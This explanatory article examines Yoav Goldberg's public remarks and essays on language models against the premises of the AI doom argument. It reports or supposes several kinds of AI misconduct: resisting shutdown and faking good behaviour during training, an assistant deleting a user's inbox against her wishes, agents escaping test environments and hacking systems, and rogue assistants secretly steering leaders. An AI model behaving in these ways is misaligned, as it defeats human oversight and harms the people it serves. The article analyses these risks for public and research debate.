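# Yoav Goldberg on existential risk from AI

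## Goldberg and the argument for existential risk from AI

Yoav Goldberg is an Israeli computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the study of how computers can analyse and produce human language. According to Goldberg's homepage, he is a professor at Bar-Ilan University and research director of the Israeli branch of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2), a Seattle institute that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen funded. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025), a December 2025 paper he co-wrote, lists him under both institutions. According to Goldberg's *Curriculum Vitae* (2017), he wrote his doctoral thesis at Ben-Gurion University on the automatic analysis of Hebrew syntax, spent about two years at Google Research in New York and joined Bar-Ilan in February 2013. Ai2 announced the Israeli branch, its first outside the United States, in May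 2019. Orbach (2019), in *Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence to Open Israeli Branch*, put the investment at $8.4 million. Many researchers in the field already know Goldberg's technical work, which gives them reason to read his informal essays and posts. He wrote a textbook on neural network methods for language, and the bibliography page *Yoav Goldberg* lists at least 221 papers between 2006 and 2025. One of them, written with Omer Levy in 2014, showed that a popular neural method for representing words is mathematically close to an older technique based on counting which words occur together.

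Much of Goldberg's recent commentary concerns language models, programs that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions. He has said much less about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. His few known remarks on it date from 2025 and address only parts of the argument that AI poses such a risk.

### The doom argument, premise by premise

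A doom argument is an argument that advanced AI is likely to cause such an outcome. One of the best-known versions is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, which is hosted on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the breadth of human ability. Yudkowsky lists many separate difficulties, but most versions of the argument, including his, rest on five premises.

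1. *AI reaches human ability and passes it.* Human ability here means skill across intellectual work as a whole, science and engineering included. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaZero, a program that went beyond all accumulated human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself, with no human games to copy. He sees no reason why a general system should stop at the human level either. The conclusion needs this premise because humanity as a whole can usually contain an opponent no more capable than a single person. The usual objection is that Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, while a program that learns from text alone lacks grounding, a connection between words and something outside the text, such as a task or a program's result. That objection has less force in 2026 than it had in 2023. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which they score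 a model's own outputs and strengthen the behaviour that scores high, and the scores often come from tasks with checkable results.

2. *The change comes too fast for people to correct their mistakes.* The extreme case is a fast takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within days to months. Yudkowsky expects no natural pause in which to react, but he puts more weight on what he calls the "first critical try". Engineers can learn a great deal from weak systems, yet the first serious failure of a system able to kill everyone would leave nobody to learn from it. He also sees a deadline: two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, he expects five others to have it. In his view either constraint alone, the single try or the deadline, would be a grave threat, so a slower takeoff would weaken his case without refuting it. Some premise of this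 kind is necessary because people normally make a technology safe by repairing what breaks. Critics usually object that dangerous abilities will arrive in stages, with smaller accidents along the way that give developers and governments both warning and time.

3. *The systems are goal-directed.* Goal-directedness is a system's tendency to pursue an outcome persistently across changing situations. A program that answers a question and stops shows little of it; a program that keeps trying new routes to a target after the first ones fail shows a good deal. The premise matters because of what Yudkowsky and others call instrumental convergence: very different final goals call for the same intermediate steps. More resources, greater abilities and freedom from interference would help with almost any ambitious target, so a system could resist being switched off although nobody had given it that aim.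 Without persistent goals a system could still produce harmful answers, but it would not work against the people trying to correct it. The common objection is that a language model continues text in response to a request and need not pursue anything once the reply ends. Yudkowsky's answer is that one developer's decision to build only passive systems does not bind the others, and that some less careful developer will build the dangerous kind soon afterwards.

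4. *Their goals differ from ours.* Yudkowsky starts from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any intelligence could in principle have almost any goal, so that greater intelligence brings no kindness with it. His stock example is a machine that maximises the number of paperclips. It has no hatred of people, but they consist of atoms that it could use. Alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend, is hard in his account because developers can train only under safe conditions, while the good behaviour has to hold under dangerous ones. A system might also learn to look well-behaved in order to get through training. The conclusion depends on this premise because a powerful, persistent system with humane goals would be a benefit. Against it, critics point out that machine learning has picked up subtle human concepts from examples, such as what a face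 looks like, and might pick up human values in the same way. Defenders reply that a system can have an accurate model of what people value without acting on it, and this is one of the places where the two sides most often talk past each other.

5. *They gain enough power to prevail.* A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. By itself that may amount to no more than an expensive accident, if the operators notice and shut the system down. To get from there to extinction, the argument has to show that the system would win. Yudkowsky holds that a sufficiently capable system with internet access could make itself independent of human infrastructure, and he illustrates this with a system that invents its own molecular manufacturing and gets unwitting people to carry out the first physical steps. Sceptics usually answer that intelligence cannot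 replace experiments, materials, factories and human cooperation, all of which take time and leave traces that defenders can notice.

Yudkowsky sets a low standard for success in his version of the argument. He says he would accept a powerful system with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and he does not ask for a proof of safety or a perfect match with human values. He claims that current methods do not meet even this standard. He thinks people would solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

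Because the conclusion needs all five premises, its probability by this route is the product of five numbers, each conditional on the premises before it:

P(doom) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4)

Someone who gives each step a probability of 90% arrives at about 59% for the conclusion. At 80% per step the result is about 33%, and at 50% it is about 3%. These figures are only illustrations, and other routes to catastrophe, such as deliberate misuse by people, would add to the total. Still, two people can reach conclusions that differ by a factor of about twenty without either finding any premise absurd. A remark on one premise therefore reveals little about a person's view of the whole argument. A researcher may think today's language models are badly flawed and still worry about their successors. Another may expect AI to outdo people at most work but doubt that it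 would seize power.

### The public debate since 2023

For most of its history, this argument circulated among a fairly small group of philosophers, programmers and AI researchers. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022, brought it a wider audience. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch (Hu, 2023, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, Reuters). Goldberg's essay on what large language models can and cannot do also dates from January 2023.

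Two public appeals followed in the spring. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. It warned of propaganda, the automation of jobs, and the loss of control over civilisation. It cited both Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a standard work on existential risk, and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues that deals mainly with harms already under way. Signing the letter therefore did not commit anyone to the doom argument.

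The second appeal was narrower. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced on 30 May that leading researchers and executives had endorsed a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader from Meta had signed. The sentence does not give a probability of extinction or explain how it would happen. The organisers kept it short on purpose. According to the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the aim was to open up discussion of risks that people found difficult to raise. A signatory could think extinction very unlikely and still want governments to work on the risk, much as they prepare for pandemics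 that may never happen.

Neither appeal shows Goldberg's position. His name is not in the letter or the press release, but the letter lists only a sample of its signatories and the press release lists only the notable ones, so this does not show that he declined to sign.

As of late 2026, the dispute is still unsettled and has moved into national politics. On a May 2026 episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender, her co-host Alex Hanna and their guest Nathalie Maréchal criticised the US senator Bernie Sanders for taking up the fear that a superintelligent AI will take over the world.

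### Three kinds of evidence about Goldberg's views

What Goldberg thinks about all this has to come from three sorts of writing: short posts, informal essays and research papers.

Posts are the most direct source for Goldberg's views, and they include his 2025 remarks on rogue AI. A post can show what someone was willing to say in public on a given day, but it seldom shows how confident he was, what he meant by his terms or whether he still agrees a year later. Tone can also be hard to judge. On 3 July 2025, Goldberg laughed off on Bluesky the idea that modern machine learning rests on linear algebra, and said that researchers mostly borrow the notation. The next day he advised anyone who really wanted to understand deep learning to begin with category theory, a far more abstract branch of mathematics. Readers of both posts would probably take the second as a joke, but someone who saw only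 that one might quote it as his opinion. When a researcher asks his followers whether they have read a particular forecast, the question shows that he is interested in the forecast, but not whether he believes it.

In an essay, a writer can give reasons, exceptions and degrees of confidence, and readers can safely take an essay under one name as that person's opinion. But an essay from January 2023 describes the models of that time, and its author may have changed his mind as the models changed. An essay on what language models can do also bears mainly on the first premise, that AI will reach and pass human ability. Readers can't tell from it what the author thinks about takeoff speed or the balance of power between people and machines.

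Research papers give the best evidence about technical questions and the weakest about personal opinion, because co-authors have to agree on the text, reviewers may make them change it, and they normally limit it to what they can support. *State over Tokens*, by Levy, Goldberg and two others, argues that reasoning text, the step-by-step text that some models write before they answer, is not a faithful explanation of how the model reached its answer. Goldberg presumably accepts that claim, since he put his name to it. The claim matters to the fourth premise of the doom argument because, if reasoning text can mislead, overseers cannot rely on reading it to find out whether a system's goals differ from theirs. But somebody who thinks catastrophe very unlikely could accept the same finding and treat it as a reason for better tools or for less trust in chatbots. Goldberg's co-authorship is therefore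 evidence of how he thinks these models work, but any statement about how likely he thinks extinction is would need separate evidence in his own words.

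## What Goldberg has said publicly about rogue AI

Goldberg's most direct remark about rogue AI is a Bluesky post from 29 October 2025. He opens with a question, in quotation marks, about whether he is afraid that in a future where world leaders and other influential people use AI assistants, a rogue AI will use this access to control the world. He answers "well maybe", and adds that he worries more about a near future in which such people act on "random AI advice". He does not say who asked the question, and he may have written it himself.

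In his answer, Goldberg ranks two dangers without denying either. He was asked whether he was afraid, so "well maybe" most naturally concedes a little fear, or at least leaves the possibility open. He could have called the idea absurd or likely, but did neither. He may worry more about bad advice because he thinks it is more probable, closer in time, or easier for people to do something about. "Near future" suggests timing, but doesn't exclude the other reasons.

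The question also concerned only one route to catastrophe, a takeover through the assistants of powerful people. Even a flat "no" from Goldberg would have left his views on most of the subject unknown, because someone can doubt that route and still fear others. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, a talk about artificial superintelligence, argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power such systems will confer, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He thinks many people wrongly dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible.

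### What each danger requires

To gain control through leaders' assistants, a rogue AI would need goals, concealment and effective influence, all at once.

The system would have to pursue some outcome persistently, across many conversations and probably many users. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) lists reasons people expect such systems, including that goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable and that training may produce it even when nobody intends it, before looking for holes in the case. The goal need not resemble human ambition. A commentary on the Hebrew news site Zman Yisrael, *ה־AI לא צריך לחשוב כמו אדם כדי להכחיד את האנושות* (2026) ("AI need not think like a human to wipe out humanity"), describes warnings from senior industry figures about systems that mislead their developers, copy themselves and prevent their own shutdown simply to complete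 an assigned task, without consciousness or a survival instinct.

Concealment is harder than it may seem. The assistant's advice would have to look sound for a long time to the leader, the leader's staff and the company that runs the system, who have reasons to check it. Influencing events would also be hard, because leaders hear from other advisers, and parliaments, courts, rivals and incompetence often stop their decisions from having the intended effect. Even a system that reliably changed what a president said in a meeting would be some way from controlling a country.

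Bad advice from a language model can do harm without any planning, if the answer is unreliable and the user trusts it. In *Some remarks on Large Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) had already written that the models can pass from well-founded statements to invention, with no explicit mechanism for telling them apart. An official with ten minutes before a meeting may have no way to check a fluent answer before relying on it.

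The word "random" in Goldberg's post matters because random errors point in different directions, so some cancel out and others produce visible failures that people can correct. A rogue system's errors would all push the same way, which makes a rogue assistant far more dangerous per decision. But both dangers depend on a leader who follows an assistant without checking. The same precautions would therefore help with both: an independent second source, a record of what the assistant wrote, and a named person who answers for the decision. Goldberg does not draw this connection in the post, but it means someone who shares his ranking of the two dangers and someone who reverses it could support many of the same rules.

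### Evidence on both dangers

When Goldberg wrote the post, leaders were already consulting chatbots. In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist published ChatGPT records it had obtained from the office of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister at the time, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. His spokesman said he gave them no security-sensitive information. These cases are good evidence that officials use chatbots, but only weak evidence about whether this causes damage, because no one has traced a harmful decision to a chatbot in either case.

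Officials also may not know how reliable their tools are. The 2025 newsletter *AI 114 liars sycophants and cheaters* complains that policymakers try AI once and then assume it has hardly changed. It quotes Dave Karsten, who saw the same pattern in Washington among people who had last used ChatGPT 18 months earlier. This suggests that many officials cannot judge when to follow AI's advice. It doesn't show that they follow bad advice, since outdated impressions can lead to too little trust as well as too much.

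Another Israeli academic, Uzi Haddad of the Jerusalem College of Technology, has since ranked the dangers in a similar way. *Israeli AI expert shatters scariest doomsday scenarios* (Kempinski, 2026) reports his view that the real danger may be people who depend on AI so heavily that they lose the ability to think for themselves. Haddad's worry goes further than Goldberg's in one respect, because such dependence could do harm even if every answer AI gave were correct.

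The evidence on rogue behaviour has grown considerably since October 2025. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people install on their own computers, began mass-deleting the inbox of Meta's director of AI safety. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The assistant acted against its user's wishes, so it fits the definition of rogue AI, but it concealed nothing and influenced nobody. Krebs on Security also describes users who leave the controls of their OpenClaw installations open to the internet. If a leader's assistant were exposed in this way, human attackers could get in through it even if the AI had no goals of its own.

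The 2026 containment incidents are more serious. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. In December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

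These incidents are strong evidence that containment can fail, which makes that part of the rogue-AI story much easier to believe. Systems under test crossed boundaries that their developers had meant to hold, even at companies with large safety teams. The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI could control world leaders, because secretly steering a government would take patience, knowledge of politics and a stable purpose as well as the technical skill needed to break out of a test environment. Goldberg's post is almost a year older than OpenAI's September pause, so it cannot show how he would rank the dangers now.

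### Testing the ranking with numbers

Goldberg attached no figures to either danger. Invented ones can show what his ranking depends on. Suppose that a rogue AI has a 0.1% chance of taking control through leaders' assistants, and that this would cost 1,000 units of harm. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance of a serious decision that rests on bad AI advice, at a cost of 2 units. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the cost:

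- Rogue AI: 0.001 × 1,000 = 1
- Bad advice: 0.20 × 2 = 0.4

On these numbers, the rogue AI deserves more worry, although it is 200 times less likely. If its probability were 0.01%, its expected loss would drop to 0.1 and the other risk would deserve more worry. The two expected losses are equal when the probability of rogue AI is 0.04%, or one in 2,500.

If leaders took the same 20% risk every year, the expected loss from bad advice over ten years would be 4 units, compared with 1 unit from a 0.1% chance of a rogue AI over the same decade. So a person could accept the expected-loss method and still agree with Goldberg.

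People who work on existential risk usually reply that severity can outweigh likelihood. A society can recover from a foolish decision but not from extinction or a permanent loss of control, so a loss of 1,000 units may be far too low a figure for those outcomes. Many would also reject the 0.1% probability. *The Problem*, an essay on the case for extreme danger, quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying that 10% would be a reasonable figure for the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years. In April 2024 he put the existential threat above 50%. *The basic case for doom* gets a lower number by giving four premises odds of 50%, 60%, 30% and 70%, which multiply to about 6%. Its author would bet against catastrophe but still considers the risk serious. If 6% replaced 0.1% in the example above, the expected loss from rogue AI would be 60 units, and the estimate could be a hundred times too high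 without changing the order. But these estimates cover AI catastrophe in general, and the route through leaders' assistants could account for only a small part of them.

A defender of Goldberg's ranking would naturally answer that tiny probabilities are guesses. There are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate, and no existing measurement can distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%, yet the ranking depends on that difference. If the assumed harm can also grow without limit, almost any guess will put AI takeover first. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* takes this argument furthest, advising readers to dismiss low-confidence long-range forecasts and attend to harms that people can already observe. *The basic case for doom* also cautions against taking its 6% figure too literally and offers it as a rough order of magnitude.

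This is a good objection to precise forecasts, but it supports Goldberg's ranking less than it first seems to. A person who cannot tell 0.1% from 0.01% also cannot know that the true figure is below 0.04%. Timing supports the ranking better, because bad advice is already a problem, and institutions can test remedies now and learn fairly soon whether they work. That is a reason to address bad advice first, but not to address it alone.

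### His question about *AI 2027*

On 2 November 2025, four days after the rogue-AI post, Goldberg asked his followers how many of them were aware of *AI 2027* and how many had read it. He added that he was curious what they thought.

*AI 2027* is a detailed fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In the story's version of 2025, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but the agents bungle many tasks and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, agents improve gradually through 2026, and in 2027 become good enough at programming to speed up AI research itself. Far superhuman systems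 follow within months, in a fast takeoff. The date was never firm, and Kokotajlo's own median estimate had already moved from 2027 to 2028 when the scenario came out.

The scenario then splits into two endings, and officials rely heavily on AI in both. In the "race" ending, developers continue despite signs that their system has goals they did not intend. Officials who work with its successor come to trust it and give it more authority. A co-author told Lawfare that people fully recognise the difference in goals only after they have put the AIs in charge of everything. In the "slowdown" ending, researchers solve the technical problem, and control passes to an oversight committee that includes the president and company chiefs. The AIs obey, but a handful of people hold enormous power through them.

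The race ending contains the danger Goldberg had been asked about a few days earlier, and shows how the danger that worried him more could turn into it. The officials in the story follow advice that has proved excellent, and they stop checking it because checks so rarely find anything. As assistants become more reliable, the harm from random errors should fall, but trust in them should grow, giving a rogue system more opportunity. If so, Goldberg's ranking could be right for the unreliable assistants of 2025 but wrong for later ones.

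Goldberg states no view on any of this in his question, and the co-authors' organisation, AI Futures Project, has since revised parts of the original scenario. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only one month behind, because by early 2026 several companies seemed to be competing for the lead.

### Agents and caution

Goldberg came closest to the subject of goal-directedness in a post of 14 June 2025, which responded to people who dismissed AI agents as "just software around LLMs" (large language models). He called this true by definition but beside the point. Software has no magic in it, he argued, but it does have engineering and best practices, which nobody yet had for systems that involve language models. The post is about how people build agents and does not suggest that agents might form goals of their own. It is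 consistent with his later worry about leaders, since an assistant that engineers do not know how to build dependably is a poor basis for government decisions. It would be equally consistent with a worry about rogue AI, because containing an AI is also an engineering problem.

The statements found do not establish Goldberg's view of existential risk. In them, he gives no probability of catastrophe, takes no position on fast takeoff, does not judge the risk community's priorities and announces no change of mind on any of these.

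His 2023 essay does include a short comment on social consequences in general. To the complaint that nobody knows what effects language models may have on society, Goldberg replied that this is true of any new technology: "Let's find out. We can try and be careful about it." He saw the unknown effects as one more thing to study, not as a reason to find the models less interesting. That attitude works well for mistakes that people can observe and repair, such as a minister's reliance on a wrong answer. Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try concerns mistakes that people would discover only through the catastrophe itself, when it would be too late to repair them. Goldberg was writing about the first release of ChatGPT, and the difference hardly mattered for a system of that kind.

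## His essays on what language models can do

That comment comes from *Some remarks on Large Language Models*, which Goldberg published in January 2023, just over a month after ChatGPT's release. He starts with two things he had said years earlier that seem to conflict. In a popular lecture he gave between about 2014 and 2017, he told audiences that perfect language modelling would amount to human intelligence. Around the same time, someone on an academic panel asked what he would do with unlimited computing power and labour, and he answered that he would train a really huge language model, "just to show that it doesn't solve everything".

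### The guessing game

The lecture used a game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, invented in 1951. One person picks a text and hides everything after a certain point. The players try to guess the next letter in as few tries as possible. A language model plays much the same game, usually with tokens (words or pieces of words) in place of letters.

Some guesses need only spelling or grammar. After "the childre", the next letter is almost certainly "n". But to complete a mathematical proof, or to continue a conversation between two people who have fallen out, a player has to work out what the text is about and what a person in that situation would write. Because the game allows any text, Goldberg argued that playing it at human level would mean solving every other problem in AI, and he called it "AI-complete". He also mentioned an objection, that people sometimes rely on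 images and other perceptions that a text model never receives.

This argument is about the game, regardless of who or what plays it. Goldberg's answer on the panel was about the machines of the time, and he did not believe that even the largest would come close to perfect play. The two statements are consistent, but he concedes that he was "sort of" wrong, because by 2023 the models could do everything he had been thinking of when he said they would not solve everything. He thinks the change came somewhere between 60 billion and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

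Goldberg had also told his audiences that people are great at the game without practice and that computers are poor at it. This was out of date by the time he wrote the essay. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people guessed the next token in random passages of web text. They were right 29% of the time, against 56% for OpenAI's GPT-3, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every player. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and did no better than the rest. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words, so some of it may come from the awkward way models split up text.

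A second experiment measured perplexity, which falls as a person or model gives more probability to the actual next token. Nobody can state a probability for each of some 50,000 tokens, so 54 participants compared two candidates at a time, and the researchers estimated the human score from those comparisons. Fairly small models again had lower perplexity than the participants.

A model of that size plainly lacks human-like intelligence, so a model can beat people's average score without it. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that one reason is that models can store more general knowledge than people, and adds that a good predictor may still be poor at planning. Goldberg's claim holds only if "human level" means matching people on the hard guesses as well as the easy ones. The hard ones barely affect the average score. Suppose that one token in a thousand requires expert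 reasoning, and that a model gets 56% of all tokens right but misses every one of those. Mastering them would raise its score to 56.1%. Goldberg probably meant this stricter standard, since he wrote of completing every possible text, including advanced mathematics and philosophy.

### What instructions, code and feedback added

Another reason Goldberg concedes only "sort of" is that ChatGPT was no longer a language model in the sense he had meant. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on existing text from books and the web. He argues that such a model can relate the word "blue" to other words, but not to the colour in the real world. He describes three further steps that led to ChatGPT, and credits the first two with adding some grounding.

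First, people wrote instructions together with good responses, such as a request to summarise a text, the text and a summary. The word "summarise" then appears consistently alongside summarising, which ties the word to a task. Goldberg accepts that similar examples already exist on the web, but he thinks direct instruction is much easier to learn from, just as it is easier to learn what a dog is when someone points one out than by overhearing talk about dogs.

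The developers also added code to the training data. Programmers often write a comment that describes what the next lines do, so the data pairs a human intention with a precise program. Goldberg guessed that developers were also training on programs together with their outputs, which he considered an even stronger form of grounding.

He finds the third step, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the least interesting. In his description, people act out conversations between a user and an AI, and the model learns from them how dialogue works and when to refuse. He leaves out that developers usually also ask people to compare several of the model's own answers, then train it to give more of the kind they prefer. This is the part of the method closest to later training on tasks with checkable results.

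Some readers doubted how far this grounding goes. One was half convinced about words such as "summarise" and "translate", which refer to operations on text, but asked whether the same training could ground "floor", "chair" or "dog". Another objected that programming languages are languages too, so a model that learns from code never gets outside language. The second objection is weaker when a program is run, because its output depends on what the computer does. Goldberg replied on 13 January that he believed grounding was partial and that he could not tell how far it extended. He did not find the question very interesting, because artificial general intelligence had never been one of his aims.

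### Criticisms he sets aside and limits he takes seriously

Goldberg calls a group of criticisms "common-yet-boring". He accepts most of them but thinks they have little to do with what the models can do. He answers the complaint that models do not really understand language with "Sure. They don't. So what?" and is happy with approximate understanding. He grants that models are expensive but says that costs fall. He says models reproduce stereotypes because the people who wrote the text hold them, and that this calls for care in using the models but does not make them less interesting. He also grants that they do not cite sources, but notes that people rarely trace what they know to a single source either. He rejects the claim that models learn from the form of language alone, because they also learn from instructions and code. When critics call the models mere statistics, he points out how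 many wrong ways there are to combine words and how many of them the models avoid. In his January reply he softened the "boring" label, saying that the topics bored him only in this debate and that anyone who uses a model as a source of knowledge has good reason to want citations.

He takes some more specific limits seriously. Models lack knowledge about their own knowledge, which bears on his later research into misleading output. They are also poor at relating texts to each other. A model that trains on ten news reports cannot determine whether they describe one event or ten similar ones, so it is badly equipped to form a coherent picture of the world. It also lacks a notion of time. If one text has Obama as president and another has him out of office, nothing in the training shows which came later.

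His doubts about numbers come from the way models split text into word pieces. These pieces do not correspond conveniently to numbers, and a model has no consistent way to learn that 8 comes after 7. "I suspect they will not get very far without some more explicit modeling", he wrote. He was less certain about rare events, but he doubted that models could recall unusual facts or find every instance of something, because they favour common cases.

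Goldberg thought the biggest technical problem was the need for data. Developers had used trillions of words to get good results in English, and few other languages have so much digital text. He mentioned Hebrew, his native language, as well as German, French and Arabic. Translation into English and back would help only superficially, because English text does not cover the customs, places and history of other societies. Part of the answer might be to separate knowledge of facts from the ability to use language and reason. Researchers could then perhaps reuse the reasoning part across languages and control biases better. Many people were already connecting models to searchable documents. Goldberg suspected there was a more fundamental solution, but admitted that his intuitions about such things had a poor record.

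When readers proposed fixes for particular limits, he told them to go ahead, and said they could discuss it once it was done.

### The mathematics prediction in 2026

In mathematics, developers have now done it. The weakness Goldberg described was real. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls people mocking leading models because they could not multiply numbers consistently. Understanding AI's August 2026 article *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* dates the trouble with arithmetic to only three years earlier. In mid-2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils.

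Models next made progress in research mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had put to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. One paper rules out a large region where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function might have lain; their positions determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models had found the proof on 18 October, and a computer-checkable version in the language Lean was ready a day later. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, which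 djbinder describes as arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

Goldberg's forecast about language models and mathematics was wrong by a wide margin. He could defend a narrower version, because he was writing mainly about how models represent numbers, and a proof about waves contains little arithmetic. The 2026 results show that the way models represent numbers mattered much less than he expected, though they do not show that word pieces represent numbers well. One likely reason it mattered less is that models now work on a problem for a long time before they answer. Leech and colleagues estimate that the average OpenAI result took about three hours of computing, very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, so the model did not mostly search for exceptions to other people's conjectures.

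Scientific American also provides evidence on rare items. It reports that the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of the many problems Paul Erdős left behind and got a reference to an existing solution. He and a colleague, Mark Sellke, then used ChatGPT to find forgotten solutions to nine more and partial solutions to another 11. AI tools have helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column of a website that tracks them, mostly through this kind of literature search.

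These solutions were obscure enough for specialists to have missed them. Matching an old paper with a question posed elsewhere also involves relating two texts, so the episode counts against two of Goldberg's limits. It counts less against his doubt about finding *every* instance, because nobody knows how many solutions the searches missed. A chatbot with web access can also find a paper without having retained anything about it from training.

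### His dispute with critics of language models

Two years before the essay, Goldberg had disagreed with one of the best-known critiques of language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. In it, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked how big a language model can be before it is too big. They recommended weighing environmental impact and financial cost first, documenting training data carefully, and encouraging research into alternatives to ever larger models. They used "stochastic parrot" to mean a model that strings together patterns from its training data without understanding their meaning.

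In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, Goldberg (2021) endorses most of the *Stochastic Parrots* paper and urges people to read it. He agrees that a large dataset is not necessarily diverse or good. He rejects the paper's focus on model size, arguing that environmental impact depends on efficiency and that some larger models need less computation than smaller ones. Small models can also learn from bad data, produce racist text and be impossible to interpret, and he feared that the public would think they were safe. One reader replied that size does affect how well people can understand a model, since researchers could exhaustively examine a model with 100 parameters if it could write as well as GPT-3. This is a good counterexample to Goldberg's claim that size has nothing to do with the paper's concerns.

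His other objection is political. He read the paper as demanding that models reflect the world as it should be, from a North American, left-leaning point of view, without acknowledging the alternative view that they should reflect language as people use it. A model trained without slurs cannot recognise them, and scholars who study political speech need offensive language included too. He would often handle offensive output in the finished application rather than change the model. A day later, after an exchange with Gebru, he added that the passage could also be a list of risks for users to weigh, which would remove most of the disagreement. Several readers thought the passage had always been such a list. One of them also doubted that web text fairly represents how people use language, and pointed out that models can amplify a bias in their data, which weakens the case for leaving the data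 as it is.

Goldberg wrote in 2021 that the dangers of language models did not grow with size, and in 2023 he reported that their abilities had jumped with size. Both can be true, because the 2021 dispute was about harms such as bias and pollution. The doom argument is about dangers that come from what a system is able to do, and those would grow with size if ability does.

### What this implies for the doom argument

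Goldberg does not discuss extinction in the 2023 essay, and his list of limits gives little reassurance about it. Later models need not share the limits of 2023 models, and developers overcame the one on mathematics in less than four years. His guessing-game argument gives some support to the first premise, that AI will reach and pass human ability. The argument gives no reason to think AI will stop short of human ability, and if very good prediction requires human-like intelligence, training for better prediction is one possible way to produce it.

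Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a text can demand more skill than writing it. He is replying to the assumption, held by many people, that human ability is a ceiling for language models because a program that imitates human writing should get no smarter than the writers. One of his examples is a list of products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer can choose 101 and 113 and multiply them, but the model is given 11,413 and has to find the factors. He does not expect GPT models to succeed when the primes are large, but the training would still reward any improvement. The same holds for the results section of a scientific paper, because the model has to predict results that the writer only had to report.

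In reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one commenter objects that a hard task does not show that any model will master it, since size and training data are limited. Another repeats the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that errors accumulate when a model continues its own output. In a chess commentary, for instance, the model may write that a queen is gone when it is not, and then build on the mistake. Yudkowsky answered that he was only rebutting the idea that imitation sets a ceiling. He is right on that narrow point, but a person can accept it and still doubt that a particular kind of model will master the task. The first objection is close to the distinction Goldberg drew on the panel between what perfect play would require and what the machines of the day could achieve.

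The 2026 proofs settle part of this for mathematics. No human had written them, so at this task the models surpassed the people whose writing they were trained on. The proofs are weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's explanation, because developers no longer train models by prediction alone. One reviewer of his post had already called the question of a model trained purely on human text "academic in 2024". The first premise hardly depends on which training method succeeds. But proofs are unusually easy to check, and progress in mathematics may not carry over to politics or manufacturing, where a rogue AI would also need to succeed.

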